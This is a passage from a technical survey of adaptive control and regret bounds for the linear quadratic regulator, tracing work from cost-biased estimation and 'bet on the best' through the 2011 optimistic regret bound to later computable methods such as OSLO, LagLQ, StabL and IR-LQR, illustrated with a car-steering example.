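| 0.65 and 0.3 | 1.587 | 0.271 | 0.729 | 2.293 |
| 0.8 and 0.6 | 1.667 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.667 |
| 1.0 and 1.0 | 1.618 | 0.618 | 0.382 | 1.618 |
| 1.5 and 2.0 | 1.481 | 0.642 | 0.358 | 1.620 |

The optimal cost peaks at the stuck driver's model, so even a slight preference for models with a lower optimal cost moves the driver away from it, but the direction is not determined. A driver who moves towards larger b overestimates the effect of the wheel but incurs almost no extra cost. Towards smaller b, the models describe a car that mostly corrects itself, so the driver steers too little. In the model with a = 0.5 and b = 0, the wheel has no effect and the best gain is 0. This model's optimal cost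 of 1.333 is well below the true optimum, but with zero gain the real car, which has a = 1, drifts without limit.

A driver who does not steer can still learn from the drift, because the car follows x' = x + w instead of the predicted x' = 0.5x + w. If the car starts at the centre line, the average log-likelihood ratio in favour of a = 1 after ten seconds is about 5.6, or odds of 280 to 1. Once the driver knows that a = 1, he can also work out that b = 1 from the old data on a − 0.5b. The expected cost over those ten seconds is 45, against about 16 for the best driver. This is tolerable because the state grows slowly. If the true values were a = 1.5 and b = 2, which also lie on the line, the deviation would grow by half every second without steering.

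### Cost-biased estimation

Borkar and Varaiya showed in 1979 that certainty equivalence can fail in the same way in controlled Markov chains. In 1982 Kumar and Becker proposed the first fix for that setting, adding a term to the likelihood to favour models with a low optimal cost. Kumar extended the idea to LQR in 1983, for a finite set of candidate models.

In the form that Campi and Kumar give it, the learner picks the A and B that minimise

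V_t(A, B) + μ_t·J(A, B), where V_t(A, B) = Σ ‖x_s − Ax_{s−1} − Bu_{s−1}‖², summed over s = 1, …, t.

Here J(A, B) is the optimal average cost for a system with parameters A and B. The learner then applies the best gain for the chosen model, as in certainty equivalence. The weight μ_t must grow without limit, but more slowly than log t.

A growing weight works when the list of models is finite. Kumar proved that any fixed wrong model's advantage in squared error over the true model stays bounded. A finite list has a largest such advantage, so the cost term eventually outweighs it for any model whose optimal cost is above J⋆.

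The stuck driver can take a long time to switch to the true model. Suppose there are only two candidates, the truth and the model a = 0.8, b = 0.6, and early noise has given the wrong model an advantage of d in squared error. Under K = 0.5 both predict the same closed loop, so d never changes. The optimal costs differ by 0.0486, and the driver switches to the truth when 0.0486·μ_t exceeds d. With μ_t = √(log t), this takes 69 seconds if d = 0.1, about 22 million seconds if d = 0.2, and more than 10⁴⁵ seconds if d = 0.5. A weight ten times as large would cut the last wait to about three seconds. The theorem holds for both weights and provides no basis for choosing between them.

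Kumar also extended the method in 1983 to nonlinear systems with general state spaces, again for a finite list of candidate models. An optimal-cost result therefore existed for some nonlinear systems long before a regret bound existed for linear ones. Even in the linear case, the step from a finite list to a continuum of models held up the theory for another fifteen years. Some model in a continuum always fits the noise better than the true model does, and the best fit's advantage grows without limit.

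Campi and Kumar got around this by comparing the chosen model with a stand-in for the true one. The stand-in agrees with the least-squares estimate in the directions where information keeps accumulating, and with the true A and B in all other directions. Least squares converges to the truth in the first set of directions, so the stand-in does too. Its excess squared error over the least-squares fit stays bounded, unlike that of the true model. The cost term then rules out every model with an optimal cost above J⋆, just as it does for a finite list.

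Campi and Kumar still had to show that the real system does as well as the chosen models predict. A model that predicts the wrong closed loop soon accumulates squared error. From this they prove that, for any fixed ρ > 0, the gain differs from the best one by more than ρ on at most a constant times μ_t of the first t steps. The real closed loop may be unstable on those steps. If each of them multiplies the state by at most g, then n of them multiply it by at most gⁿ. Because n grows more slowly than log t, gⁿ grows more slowly than any positive power of t, and the stable steps in between bring the state back down. This is the main reason for requiring μ_t to grow more slowly than log t, though they suspect that the requirement is stricter than necessary.

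Their final theorem is that the average cost converges to J⋆ with probability 1. It requires Gaussian noise, a fully observed state, and a known, closed and bounded set of models with the true system in its interior. It does not cover a set of true systems with zero volume. Every model in the set must be reachable, meaning the inputs can bring the state to any value. For the car, this excludes b = 0 but not a = 0.25 with b = −0.5, whose best gain also destabilises the real car. They prove that such gains are rare, so they don't need to exclude them in advance.

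In *A Self-Optimizing Adaptive LQG Control Scheme for Input-Output Systems*, Prandini and Campi (2000) dealt with linear systems in input-output form and added a second term to the criterion to keep the estimate from changing too quickly. Campi and Kumar point out that a central step of their own analysis relies on LQR having exactly one optimal gain, an obstacle for general nonlinear systems that neither paper removed.

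### Bet on the best

Campi had published a simpler formulation the year before, which he named the "bet on the best" principle. It applies the optimistic rule to the set of models that the data have not yet falsified, and Colin and colleagues treat the two names as equivalent.

Campi's argument anticipates the inequality behind the later regret bounds, that the learner either incurs a cost of at most J⋆ or collects data that falsify the selected model. To prove a theorem from this, he imposes two conditions on the falsification test. First, the set of unfalsified models must contain the true system from some time on. Second, the test must eventually reject any sequence of selected models under which the long-run average cost exceeds the average of the costs those models predicted. Under these conditions, the average cost converges to J⋆. Neither condition requires linear dynamics or quadratic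 costs, so the whole difficulty is finding a test that meets them for a given class of systems.

For one-dimensional LQR, Campi proposes the set of models θ = (a, b) with

(θ − θ̂_t) V_t (θ − θ̂_t)ᵀ ≤ p_t,

where θ̂_t is the least-squares estimate and V_t is now the matrix that records how much the states and inputs have varied in each direction. This is the same kind of ellipsoid as in linear bandits. Its radius p_t has to grow faster than log Σx² for the truth to stay inside, and more slowly than the square of that logarithm for the test to remain sharp enough. Campi assumes that the possible models form a known bounded set without b = 0. The bandit ellipsoid of 2011 contains the truth at all times with a stated probability, whereas this one is certain to contain it only from some unknown time on.

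The left-hand side of Campi's condition equals the amount by which a model's squared error exceeds the smallest possible. The bet-on-the-best method therefore minimises the optimal cost subject to a limit on the squared error, while the cost-biased estimator minimises a weighted sum of the two. For the driver with two candidates, if the better-fitting candidate sets the baseline, the true one enters the set as soon as p_t exceeds d, and the driver switches to it at once. The size of the gap between their optimal costs does not affect the timing of this switch, whereas under the cost-biased estimator the small gap of 0.0486 caused the long wait. Bittanti and Campi (2006), in *Adaptive Control of Linear Time Invariant Systems*, formalised bet on the best as a general cost-biased principle, and noted that it may reach optimality where more standard versions of cost-biasing fail.

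Probing noise was an alternative to optimism. In *Adaptive continuous-time linear quadratic Gaussian control*, Duncan, Guo and Pasik-Duncan combined randomised least-squares estimates with probing noise that fades over time. They assumed only that the system is controllable and observable, and did not require a known bounded set of models.

These optimality results for LQR were asymptotic. They show only that regret grows more slowly than T, which would be true even of a regret of T/log T. After a million steps, that regret would be about 72,000, or 0.072 per step, and halving the average would take a million times as many steps. A regret of √T would be only 1,000 after a million steps. Campi and Kumar's proof counts the steps on which the gain is off by at least ρ, but this does not give a rate either, because it leaves out steps with smaller errors and the constant in the count can be arbitrarily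 large for smaller ρ. Campi states explicitly that performance over any finite time has no effect on a long-run average. Abbasi-Yadkori and Szepesvári's 2011 bound was the first for LQR to limit regret over a finite number of steps.

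## The 2011 regret bound for the linear quadratic regulator

Abbasi-Yadkori and Szepesvári proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, an optimistic learner can control an unknown linear system with regret of order √(T log(1/δ)), ignoring further logarithmic factors in T and a constant that depends on the system. Their learner searches a confidence set for the model with the lowest optimal cost, as in Campi's bet on the best, and adds no probing noise.

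The proof, given in full in Abbasi-Yadkori's 2012 thesis, starts from the inequality Regret(T) ≤ Σ (c_t − J̃_t), which holds for any dynamics. Nearly every later step relies on a property of linear systems that nonlinear systems need not have.

### The algorithm

Write the unknown matrices side by side as Θ = [A B], and stack the state on top of the input as z = (x, u). The dynamics become

x_{t+1} = Θ⋆z_t + w_{t+1}.

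With n state variables and m inputs, z has d = n + m entries. This is the reward equation of a linear bandit with n outputs instead of one, so the learner can estimate Θ⋆ by the same regularised least squares:

V_t = λI + Σ z_s z_sᵀ and Θ̂_t = (Σ x_{s+1} z_sᵀ) V_t⁻¹, summed over s = 1, …, t − 1.

The confidence set is the ellipsoid from linear bandits, with a radius that allows for n outputs:

tr[(Θ − Θ̂_t) V_t (Θ − Θ̂_t)ᵀ] ≤ β_t, where √β_t = nL√(2 log(√(det V_t / det λI)/δ)) + √λ·S.

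Here L is the scale of the noise, and S² is a known limit on the sum of the squared entries of Θ⋆.

This set can be very elongated. Suppose the driver from the earlier sections has kept a gain close to 0.618 for 10,000 seconds, with noise of variance 1, λ = 1, δ = 0.1 and S = 2. Then √β_t is about 5.8. The data determine the closed-loop coefficient a − 0.618b to within about 0.05. But the ellipse extends 5.8 in each direction along the line where that coefficient is constant, so a and b separately are almost unknown.

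The learner searches the part of the ellipsoid that lies in a prior set of admissible models. It picks a model whose optimal average cost is within 1/√t of the lowest there and applies that model's best gain. It keeps this gain until det V_t has more than doubled since the last change, then computes a new estimate and searches again. The search is not convex, a problem that later work worked on.

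### What the theorem assumes

| Assumption | What it buys |
|---|---|
| The learner knows Q and R, and both are positive definite | The learner can compute the optimal cost and gain of any candidate model |
| The noise has mean zero given the past, and covariance I | The noise adds the same expected cost under the true model and the chosen one |
| The noise tails are no heavier than those of a Gaussian with known scale L | The ellipsoid contains Θ⋆ at all times with high probability, and no disturbance in T steps exceeds order √(log T) |
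| The squared entries of Θ⋆ add up to at most S², with S known | The learner can set the radius of the ellipsoid, even in directions without data |
| (A, B) is controllable, meaning that the inputs can bring the state to any value | Some linear rule stabilises the system, so an optimal one exists |
| (A, Q^{1/2}) is observable, meaning that no part of the state is invisible to the cost | A finite average cost implies a stable state |
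| The closed loop of every admissible model under its own best gain satisfies ‖A − BK‖ ≤ Λ < 1 | The chosen model always predicts a shrinking state |
| Every admissible model's best gain satisfies ‖K‖ ≤ C | A bound on the state is also a bound on the input |

Some of these conditions are mild. Observability holds whenever Q is positive definite. Abbasi-Yadkori notes that stabilisability could replace controllability, and that the noise covariance could be unknown if the confidence set also covered it.

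The learner searches a prior set defined by Λ and C. With Λ = 0.9, for example, it must exclude a car with a = 1 and b = 0.1, whose best closed-loop coefficient is 0.905. Abbasi-Yadkori nevertheless considers the known limit S restrictive but not Λ and C, because the learner need not know their values. Abbasi-Yadkori's implementation ignores the prior set and searches the whole ellipsoid.

The condition on Λ is also stronger than stability, because a stable matrix can have a norm above 1. The norm is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector in one step. For example, a car's state might consist of its position and velocity, with the driver controlling only the velocity. The next position is the current position plus the velocity, whatever the driver does, so the first row of A − BK is (1, 1) and the norm is at least √2 for every gain K. A controller can easily stabilise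 this car, but the theorem as stated does not cover it. A change of coordinates would bring the norm of any one stable closed loop below 1, but the learner would need coordinates that work for all the admissible models at once.

### From the Bellman equation to three sums

Let Θ̃_t be the model in use at step t, J̃_t its optimal average cost and P̃_t its Riccati solution. As in the first section, xᵀP̃_t x is the price of state x, the extra total cost to expect from starting there. The Bellman equation states that an optimal controller's average cost plus the price of the present state equals the present cost plus the expected price of the next state:

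J̃_t + x_tᵀP̃_t x_t = c_t + E[x̃_{t+1}ᵀP̃_t x̃_{t+1}].

The state x̃_{t+1} = Θ̃_t z_t + w_{t+1} is what the next state would be if the chosen model were true. The cost c_t is the learner's actual cost, because the learner applies the input that is optimal for that model. The quadratic form of the value function is special to LQR. For general nonlinear dynamics, the Bellman equation may have no solution, and a solution need not have a simple formula.

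The next step replaces the imagined next state by the real one. Let f̃_t = Θ̃_t z_t be the predicted next state without noise, and f_t = Θ⋆z_t the real one without noise. Because the price is quadratic and the noise has covariance I, noise adds tr(P̃_t) to the expected price in both cases, and the two contributions cancel. This leaves

c_t − J̃_t = x_tᵀP̃_t x_t − E[x_{t+1}ᵀP̃_t x_{t+1}] + f_tᵀP̃_t f_t − f̃_tᵀP̃_t f̃_t.

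When these differences are added over all steps, most of the prices cancel, because the price of x_{t+1} appears with a minus sign at step t and with a plus sign at step t + 1. Three sums remain:

- **Noise:** Σ (x_{t+1}ᵀP̃_t x_{t+1} − E[x_{t+1}ᵀP̃_t x_{t+1}])
- **Controller changes:** Σ x_tᵀ(P̃_t − P̃_{t−1})x_t
- **Prediction errors:** Σ (f_tᵀP̃_t f_t − f̃_tᵀP̃_t f̃_t)

The value function is zero at the first state because the system starts at x = 0, and its value at the last state enters with a minus sign, so both terms can be dropped. Abbasi-Yadkori groups the terms slightly differently, with the same result. The tolerance of 1/√t in the search adds at most 2√T to the regret.

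For the optimistic driver of the first section, who believes that a = 1.2 and b = 1.4, the predicted closed-loop coefficient is 0.297 and the real one is 0.355. The prediction errors average 0.067σ² per second, which equals the difference between the realised cost of 1.620σ² and the predicted cost of 1.553σ². The driver's true regret is only 0.002σ² per second, so the bound is about thirty times too high. For small model errors, the gap between predicted and realised cost is proportional to the error, while the true regret is proportional to its square.

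### Noise and controller changes

Given the past, each term in the noise sum has mean zero. If every term is at most s in absolute value, Azuma's inequality bounds the sum of T terms by order s√T with high probability. Here s depends on X_T, the largest state up to time T, and on the largest possible coefficient of the squared state in the value function.

Prices are bounded because the Riccati solutions are bounded over the whole prior set. This follows from the conditions on Λ and C. Under its own best gain, a model with closed loop M = A − BK satisfies P = Q + KᵀRK + MᵀPM, so

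‖P‖ ≤ (‖Q‖ + C²‖R‖)/(1 − Λ²).

Let D be the limit on ‖P‖. With the car's cost, gains of at most 1 and Λ = 0.9, ‖P‖ is at most 10.5. Without a limit, the learner could pick a model in which even a small deviation had a very large cost, and a small error in predicting the next state would then change the cost by a large amount.

The sum for controller changes has a nonzero term only when the learner switches to a new model. Each such term is at most 2D·X_T², so it remains to count the switches. Each one requires det V_t to double. The determinant starts at λᵈ, and after T steps it is at most (λ + T(1 + C²)X_T²)ᵈ, so the number of switches is at most

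d log₂(1 + T(1 + C²)X_T²/λ).

If the car stays within 10 units of the centre line, its gains are at most 1, and λ = 1, the learner switches at most 55 times in a million seconds. A learner that searched again at every step could switch a million times, and this part of the proof would then give only a linear bound.

### Prediction errors

A difference of squares is a difference times a sum, so each term in the third sum is at most

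‖P̃_t^{1/2}(f̃_t − f_t)‖ · (‖P̃_t^{1/2}f̃_t‖ + ‖P̃_t^{1/2}f_t‖).

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum is at most the square root of the sum of the squared first factors, times the square root of the sum of the squared second factors. The second factors are at most a constant times X_T, so the second root is of order X_T√T. For the regret to be of order √T, the first root must grow no faster than logarithmically, which means that the sum of the squared prediction errors over the entire run must be nearly constant.

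The log-determinant argument from linear bandits shows that they do. Let q_t = √(z_tᵀV_t⁻¹z_t) be the learner's uncertainty about the pair of state and input at step t. Both Θ⋆ and Θ̃_t were in the ellipsoid when the learner last searched. Since then, det V_t has at most doubled, so the old ellipsoid is at most √2 times too wide in any direction, and

‖f̃_t − f_t‖ ≤ 2√(2β_T)·q_t.

The bandit argument bounds the sum of min(1, q_t²). Here q_t² can be larger than 1, because the state has no limit fixed in advance, but it is at most (1 + C²)X_T²/λ. Allowing for this, Abbasi-Yadkori obtains

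Σ ‖f̃_t − f_t‖² ≤ (16/λ)(1 + C²)X_T² β_T log(det V_T / det λI).

If X_T grows only like a power of log T, then so does the right-hand side. The prediction errors then add up to √T times logarithmic factors, the same order as the noise sum.

The argument relies on least squares generalising across the whole state space, which it can do in a linear system because data from one region determine the dynamics everywhere. A driver who has corrected many deviations of ten centimetres can predict what will happen at one metre, with an error ten times as large. The learner can be uncertain in only d independent directions, and visiting a state along one of them reduces the uncertainty along that whole direction. If the dynamics are merely smooth, a visit gives information only about nearby states, so the number of things to learn grows from d to the number of cells in a grid over the state space.

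### Keeping the state bounded

All three sums contain X_T, and nothing so far limits its size. The bound on the squared prediction errors cannot limit it, because that bound also contains X_T. The longest part of the proof is therefore spent bounding X_T.

Written in terms of the chosen model, the real system follows

x_{t+1} = (Ã_t − B̃_tK̃_t)x_t + (Θ⋆ − Θ̃_t)z_t + w_{t+1}.

The first matrix shrinks the state to at most Λ times its size, however far the state is from zero, because the closed loop is linear. If the middle term, the prediction error, stays small compared with the state, the state stays bounded. But z_t may point in a direction in which the learner has little data, and the error may then be as large as the state or larger.

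Abbasi-Yadkori shows that this can happen only a few times, because a model chosen later must also fit the earlier data. If Θ̃_t is in the ellipsoid at time t, its error at any earlier z_s is at most about √β_t. We go through the run backwards, from T to 1, collecting directions in which the models were wrong. Whenever a model's error has a component larger than some small ε outside the span of the directions collected so far, we add that direction and call the step exceptional. There can be at most d exceptional steps in d dimensions.

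At any other step s, the current model is wrong mainly in directions in which some later model was wrong too. Those later models have small errors at z_s, so the current model must have a fairly small error there as well. Apart from constants, the error is at most

ε·X + √β/εᵈ,

where X is the largest state so far. The first part comes from what lies outside the collected directions. The second part has εᵈ in the denominator because the collected directions may be nearly parallel, in which case small errors along each of them still permit a large error in between. The best choice of ε makes the total of order X^{d/(d+1)}·β^{1/(2(d+1))}.

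At an exceptional step, the proof uses only that the real closed loop A⋆ − B⋆K̃_t multiplies the state by at most some number Ψ. Over d such steps this adds a factor of (Ψ/Λ)ᵈ, and the contraction at all other steps turns the remaining errors into a geometric series. The result is

X ≤ (1/(1 − Λ)) · (Ψ/Λ)ᵈ · (G·X^{d/(d+1)}·β^{1/(2(d+1))} + noise),

where G is a constant. Since the power of X on the right is smaller than 1, this inequality fails when X is too large. Solving it shows that X_T is at most of order (log T)^{d+1}, up to a further power of log log T. Campi and Kumar also allowed the state to grow on a few bad steps, but their limit on the number of bad steps increased with time, whereas here it is d for any T.

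All of this holds only while the confidence set contains Θ⋆. For bandits with bounded rewards, setting δ = 1/T is enough to bound expected regret, because a failure adds at most order T to the regret. In LQR the state can grow exponentially after a failure, so an event of probability 1/T could still dominate the expectation. The theorem therefore gives no bound on expected regret, and Abbasi-Yadkori left that problem open.

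### The size of the constant

The state bound is exponential in the dimension for two reasons. The proof allows the state to grow by a factor of Ψ/Λ on each of d steps, and solving for X then raises the whole constant to the power d + 1. With Ψ = 2, Λ = 0.9 and all other constants set to 1, the bound on the car's state (d = 2) is about 120,000. For an object with six state variables and two inputs (d = 8), it is about 10³⁴. The regret bound contains the square of the state bound.

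The logarithmic factors are also large. For d = 8 they contribute (log T)¹⁸, and √T·(log T)¹⁸ is smaller than T only when T exceeds about 10⁸², even with every constant equal to 1. The theorem therefore establishes the rate √T but gives no useful bound on the regret of such a system over any realistic time.

In simulation the algorithm did far better than that. Abbasi-Yadkori simulated an Apache web server whose state was its processor load and memory use. The two inputs were how long to keep idle connections open and how many clients to serve at once. Over 50 runs of 10,000 steps, the optimistic learner achieved sublinear regret, while the regret of a Q-learning method, which learns the value of each action without a model, looked almost linear. But this server is safe to learn on because the eigenvalues of its matrix A are about 0.65 and 0.52, so its state returns to normal even without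 control. The experiment did not test the learner on an unstable system, the case that makes the constant so large.

### Fewer unknowns: sparse systems

Ibrahimi, Javanmard and Van Roy (2013), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for High Dimensional Linear Quadratic Systems*, put the 2011 bound at a constant times n^{n+m+2}·√T for a system with n state variables and m inputs. With six state variables and two inputs, the factor n^{n+m+2} is about 60 million. They wanted to control systems with thousands of state variables, such as an advertising campaign that tracks sales in each of some 50,000 American zip codes. They proved a regret bound of order n√T, up to logarithmic factors, for systems in which each state variable depends directly on at most k others or inputs.

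Their learner works in phases, each roughly four times as long as the one before. It holds the gain fixed during a phase, then estimates Θ⋆ from that phase's data alone, using the LASSO, a form of least squares with a penalty that sets most entries to zero. The new confidence set has half the radius of the last, and the learner picks the model in it with the lowest optimal cost. A phase of length 4ⁱ with errors of order 2⁻ⁱ contributes regret of order 2ⁱ, so the total over all phases is of order √T.

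The stuck driver's problem was that ordinary least squares could not separate A from B under a fixed gain. Sparsity solves this if only one of the models that fit the data has few enough nonzero entries. To ensure this, Ibrahimi and colleagues require that no k entries of z be close to linearly dependent under the gain in use, and that indirect influences between variables be weaker than direct ones. The car does not meet these conditions because its one state and one input both affect the next state, and under a fixed gain the input is a multiple of the state.

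The number of steps needed for a given accuracy grows only with the logarithm of d. If k = 3 and δ = 0.1, doubling the entries in z from 1,100 to 2,200 adds about 6% more steps. But with 1,100 entries, the theorem guarantees an error of at most 0.1 per row only after about 380 million steps, assuming the closed loop has norm 0.5 and the other constants take moderate values.

The factor n in the regret is modest because noise enters every state variable, so even the best controller incurs a cost of order n at each step. Ibrahimi and colleagues conclude that the total cost comes within a factor of 1 + ε of the optimum after a number of steps proportional to 1/ε² times a power of log n.

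The exponential constant disappears mainly because of the starting assumptions. The learner is given an initial controller that stabilises the true system and meets the conditions on z, and the best gain of every model close enough to Θ⋆ must do the same. The first phase brings the learner's model into that neighbourhood. From then on the real closed loop contracts at every step, so the proof need not allow for exceptional steps. The 2011 theorem assumes no such initial controller and requires contraction only under the learner's own model.

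### Weaker conditions on the system and the noise

In 2017, Faradonbeh and colleagues kept the √T rate for optimistic regulation, up to logarithms, without assuming sparsity or controllability. They require the system to be stabilisable and the noise tails not to be too heavy. A car with b = 0 and a = 0.5 is stabilisable because it returns to the centre line by itself, even though its wheel has no effect. The car with a position and a velocity also qualifies, because the condition is now on the eigenvalues of the closed loop rather than its norm.

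Their noise condition allows the probability of a disturbance larger than y to fall like exp(−y^α) for some α > 0, whereas the 2011 theorem requires α = 2. The largest of a million disturbances is about 5 if they are standard Gaussian and about 190 if the tail falls like exp(−√y). Even with these heavier tails, the largest disturbance in T steps grows only like a power of log T, so they add logarithmic factors to the regret but leave the √T factor unchanged.

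## Optimistic linear controllers that can be computed, 2019–2026

The 2011 algorithm requires the learner to find the model with the lowest optimal cost in an ellipsoid of models, but gives no procedure for finding it. The Riccati equation gives the best controller for any one known model, so the hard part is choosing the model.

### Why the search is not convex

The optimal cost of a linear system is not a convex function of the model, even for the car. A convex function is never higher at a midpoint than the average of its values at the two ends. With a = 1, the models b = 1 and b = −1 both have an optimal cost of 1.618σ², because the driver of the second car only has to turn the wheel the other way. At the midpoint, b = 0, the wheel does nothing, so the car drifts and the cost is infinite.

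A search that moves downhill from a starting model can therefore stop at a local minimum that is not the lowest. For example, if the confidence set is the part of the stuck driver's line a − 0.5b = 0.5 from a = 0.7, b = 0.4 to a = 1.2, b = 1.4, the optimal cost peaks at the driver's own model. A search that leaves the peak towards larger b ends at a model with an optimal cost of 1.553σ², while one that leaves towards smaller b ends at 1.635σ², above the true optimum of 1.618σ². In the second case, the chosen model is not optimistic, and the inequality behind the regret bound fails.

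Trying every model on a grid is not a practical alternative. A system with six state variables and two inputs has 48 unknown matrix entries, so ten values for each would give 10⁴⁸ models.

### A semidefinite program

In 2019 Cohen and colleagues gave the first efficient algorithm with regret of order √T. (The best efficient method before it had a bound of order T^(2/3).) Their algorithm, OSLO, plans with the long-run covariance of states and inputs in place of the gain. Let z = (x, u) as before, and let Z be the average of zzᵀ, with blocks Z_xx, Z_xu, Z_ux and Z_uu. For a known model Θ = [A B], the planning problem becomes

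minimise tr(QZ_xx) + tr(RZ_uu), subject to Z_xx = ΘZΘᵀ + W and Z ⪰ 0,

where Z ⪰ 0 means that Z has no negative eigenvalues. The constraint says that the covariance of the next state equals that of the present one. Cost and constraint are both linear in Z, which makes this a semidefinite program, a convex problem that standard software solves. The gain is K = −Z_uxZ_xx⁻¹. For the car with a = b = 1, the solution has Z_xx = 1.171σ² and Z_ux = −0.724σ², which gives back K = 0.618.

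If Θ is unknown too, the term ΘZΘᵀ multiplies unknowns together and convexity is lost. OSLO therefore keeps Θ fixed at the estimate Θ̂_t and loosens the constraint:

Z_xx ⪰ Θ̂_tZΘ̂_tᵀ + W − η·tr(V_t⁻¹Z)·I.

Here V_t is the data matrix, scaled so that the confidence ellipsoid has radius 1. The quantity tr(V_t⁻¹Z) is the long-run average of q², the squared uncertainty about the states and inputs that a controller visits. In effect, the program allows the noise to be treated as weaker than it is, by a larger amount for controllers that visit poorly known states and inputs.

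The program is optimistic because its minimum cannot exceed J⋆, and the learner never has to pick a model. The covariance Z⋆ of the best controller on the true system satisfies the exact constraint with Θ⋆. Cohen and colleagues prove that replacing Θ⋆ by Θ̂_t changes the term ΘZ⋆Θᵀ by at most η·tr(V_t⁻¹Z⋆) if η is at least 1 + 2‖Θ⋆‖√‖V_t‖. Z⋆ therefore also satisfies the loosened constraint, so the program's minimum is at most the cost of Z⋆, which is J⋆.

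The method needs a long warm-up. Since V_t grows in proportion to the number of steps, η must be of order √T. The proof that Z yields a stabilising gain requires the reduction in noise to stay below the actual noise variance, so the squared error in the initial estimate must be of order at most 1/√T. To achieve this, the learner runs a known stabilising controller with added random input for about √T steps. The constants can make this warm-up longer than the run itself. For the car over a million seconds, the theorem requires a and b to within about 0.0001, and learning them that precisely would take over 100 million seconds. The warm-up fits inside the run only when T exceeds roughly ten billion.

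In return, the regret bound is polynomial in the dimension, whereas the 2011 bound was exponential. Part of the improvement comes from limiting how much the state can grow when the controller changes. If each change could double the state, log₂ T changes could multiply it by T. Cohen and colleagues rule out this growth by showing that successive solutions of the program differ so little that nearly the same energy function proves stability for consecutive controllers.

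### An extra control for the model error

Abeille and Lazaric (2020), in *Efficient Optimistic Exploration in Linear-Quadratic Regulators via Lagrangian Relaxation*, borrowed UCRL2's device of treating the choice of model as part of the action. Any model in the ellipsoid differs from the estimate by some error, and at a given z this error shifts the next state by a vector e. They let the planner choose e directly, as a second input:

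x' = Âx + B̂u + e + w, with ‖e‖² ≤ β·zᵀV⁻¹z.

The limit on e is the largest shift that a model in the ellipsoid can cause at z. A limit that must hold at every step takes the problem outside LQR, so Abeille and Lazaric require it only on average over the long run. They then attach a price μ to violations and minimise the average of

xᵀQx + uᵀRu + μ(‖e‖² − β·zᵀV⁻¹z).

For a fixed μ, this is again quadratic in x, u and e, so it is an LQR problem with n + m inputs instead of m and can be solved with one Riccati equation. If the solution uses more e than the limit allows, μ is too low, and if it uses less, μ is too high. The algorithm, LagLQ, can therefore find the right μ by repeatedly halving a known interval. Narrowing an interval of length 10⁶ to 0.001 takes 30 halvings. Abeille and Lazaric prove that the best μ recovers the optimum of the problem with the average limit, and that reaching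 an accuracy of ε requires solving on the order of log(1/ε) Riccati equations.

Suppose a driver's estimates are a = b = 1, which happen to be correct, and the confidence set is a circle of radius 0.1 around them. The extra control pushes the car back towards the centre by about 11% of its deviation each second. Counting on this push, the driver steers less, with a gain of 0.537, and expects a cost of 1.468σ², but the real cost is 1.640σ². In one dimension the push corresponds to a model in the circle, a = 0.912 and b = 1.047, which the 2011 rule would also have picked. In higher dimensions the best e may not correspond to any model in the ellipsoid. The predicted cost is still at most J⋆, because the planner has more freedom than before, and Abeille and Lazaric show that regret remains of order √T.

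The one difficult case occurs near the end of the interval, where a tiny error in μ can produce a controller that far exceeds the limit on e. The controller's predicted cost is still optimistic, but the gap between it and the actual cost then has no guaranteed bound. LagLQ detects this case and switches to a backup procedure that slightly changes the cost matrix.

LagLQ also needs an initial estimate whose error is below a threshold that depends on the cost of controlling the system. With such an estimate, every controller it chooses stabilises the real system, and the bound on the state no longer grows exponentially with the dimension. For the car over a million seconds, with noise of variance 1 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 135, compared with about 120,000 from the 2011 argument.

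### Starting without a stabilising controller

OSLO and LagLQ both leave the dangerous early period to a separate procedure. *Reinforcement Learning with Fast Stabilization in Linear Dynamical Systems* (Lale, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2020) handles that period within its main algorithm, StabL. StabL follows the optimistic rule from the first step but adds Gaussian noise to the input for the first T_w steps. Optimism alone concentrates on directions where the cost could be low, and it can leave unexplored other directions that matter for stability. The noise excites all of them. After T_w steps, every optimistic controller stabilises the true system with high probability, and StabL stops adding noise.

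StabL needs only known limits on the size of the system and on the stability of its best closed loop. It keeps each controller for a minimum time so that the state can settle before the next change. Lale and colleagues bound its regret by a term of order (n + m)^(n+m)·T_w for the early period, plus √T times a polynomial in the dimensions. For six state variables and two inputs, the factor (n + m)^(n+m) is about 17 million. This factor multiplied √T in the 2011 bound, but here it multiplies only T_w, a fixed number of steps.

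Their experiments include unstable dynamics, which the 2011 web server experiment did not. On a marginally unstable system, over 200 runs of 200 steps, StabL's average regret was 15,000 and the 2011 algorithm's was 62 billion. Most of this difference comes from runs in which the state blew up. In the better half of each algorithm's runs, the averages were 8,900 for StabL and 47,000 for the 2011 algorithm. On a linear model of a Boeing 747 in flight, the averages for the better half were 5,300 and 8,900.

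StabL still has to find the lowest-cost model in the ellipsoid, so it does not solve the planning problem. In the experiments, both algorithms searched for this model by projected gradient descent, which can stop at a local minimum with a higher cost.

### A bonus in the cost

In March 2026 Bartos and colleagues proposed a simpler planner, IR-LQR. It leaves the estimated model alone and changes the cost. The new cost per step is

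xᵀQx + uᵀRu − g_t·zᵀV_t⁻¹z.

The last term is a bonus, called an intrinsic reward in machine learning, for visiting states and inputs about which the learner has little data. Because the bonus is quadratic in x and u, the problem is still an LQR problem, with new weights and a cross term between x and u, and can be solved with one Riccati equation.

The proof of optimism compares the cost of one gain K under two models. Under any model, the average cost of K is a linear function of the long-run covariance of the state, so it is enough to bound how much a model error can change that covariance. Let Δ be the difference between Θ⋆ and the estimate, and let Z be the covariance of z under K in the estimated model. The change in the state covariance is at most a constant, which depends on how fast the closed loop settles, times

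2‖Θ⋆‖·‖ZΔᵀ‖ + ‖ΔZΔᵀ‖.

Since Δ lies in the ellipsoid, the second term is at most β_t·tr(V_t⁻¹Z), and ‖ZΔᵀ‖ is at most √(β_t‖V_t‖)·tr(V_t⁻¹Z). Both bounds contain tr(V_t⁻¹Z), the long-run average of zᵀV_t⁻¹z. Bartos and colleagues therefore set

g_t = L(β_t + 2Θ̄√(β_t‖V_t‖)),

where Θ̄ is a limit on the size of the models and L collects the remaining constants. With this g_t, the average bonus of a gain is at least as large as the error in its estimated cost. Subtracting the bonus gives a figure no higher than the true cost of that gain, and this holds for every gain in a set that contains K⋆. The lowest modified cost is therefore at most J⋆.

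The estimated cost of the chosen gain is too low by at most the average bonus, and the planner subtracts that bonus from the estimate, so the gain's true cost exceeds J⋆ by at most twice the average bonus. The squared uncertainties q_t² sum to at most a power of log T, by the log-determinant argument. Since g_t is at most of order √T, the regret is also at most of order √T, up to logarithmic factors.

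The bonus changes the driver's behaviour only when the learner is more unsure about some directions of z than others. If it is equally unsure about every direction, the bonus shrinks the weights on x² and u² by the same amount, and the car's best gain stays the same.

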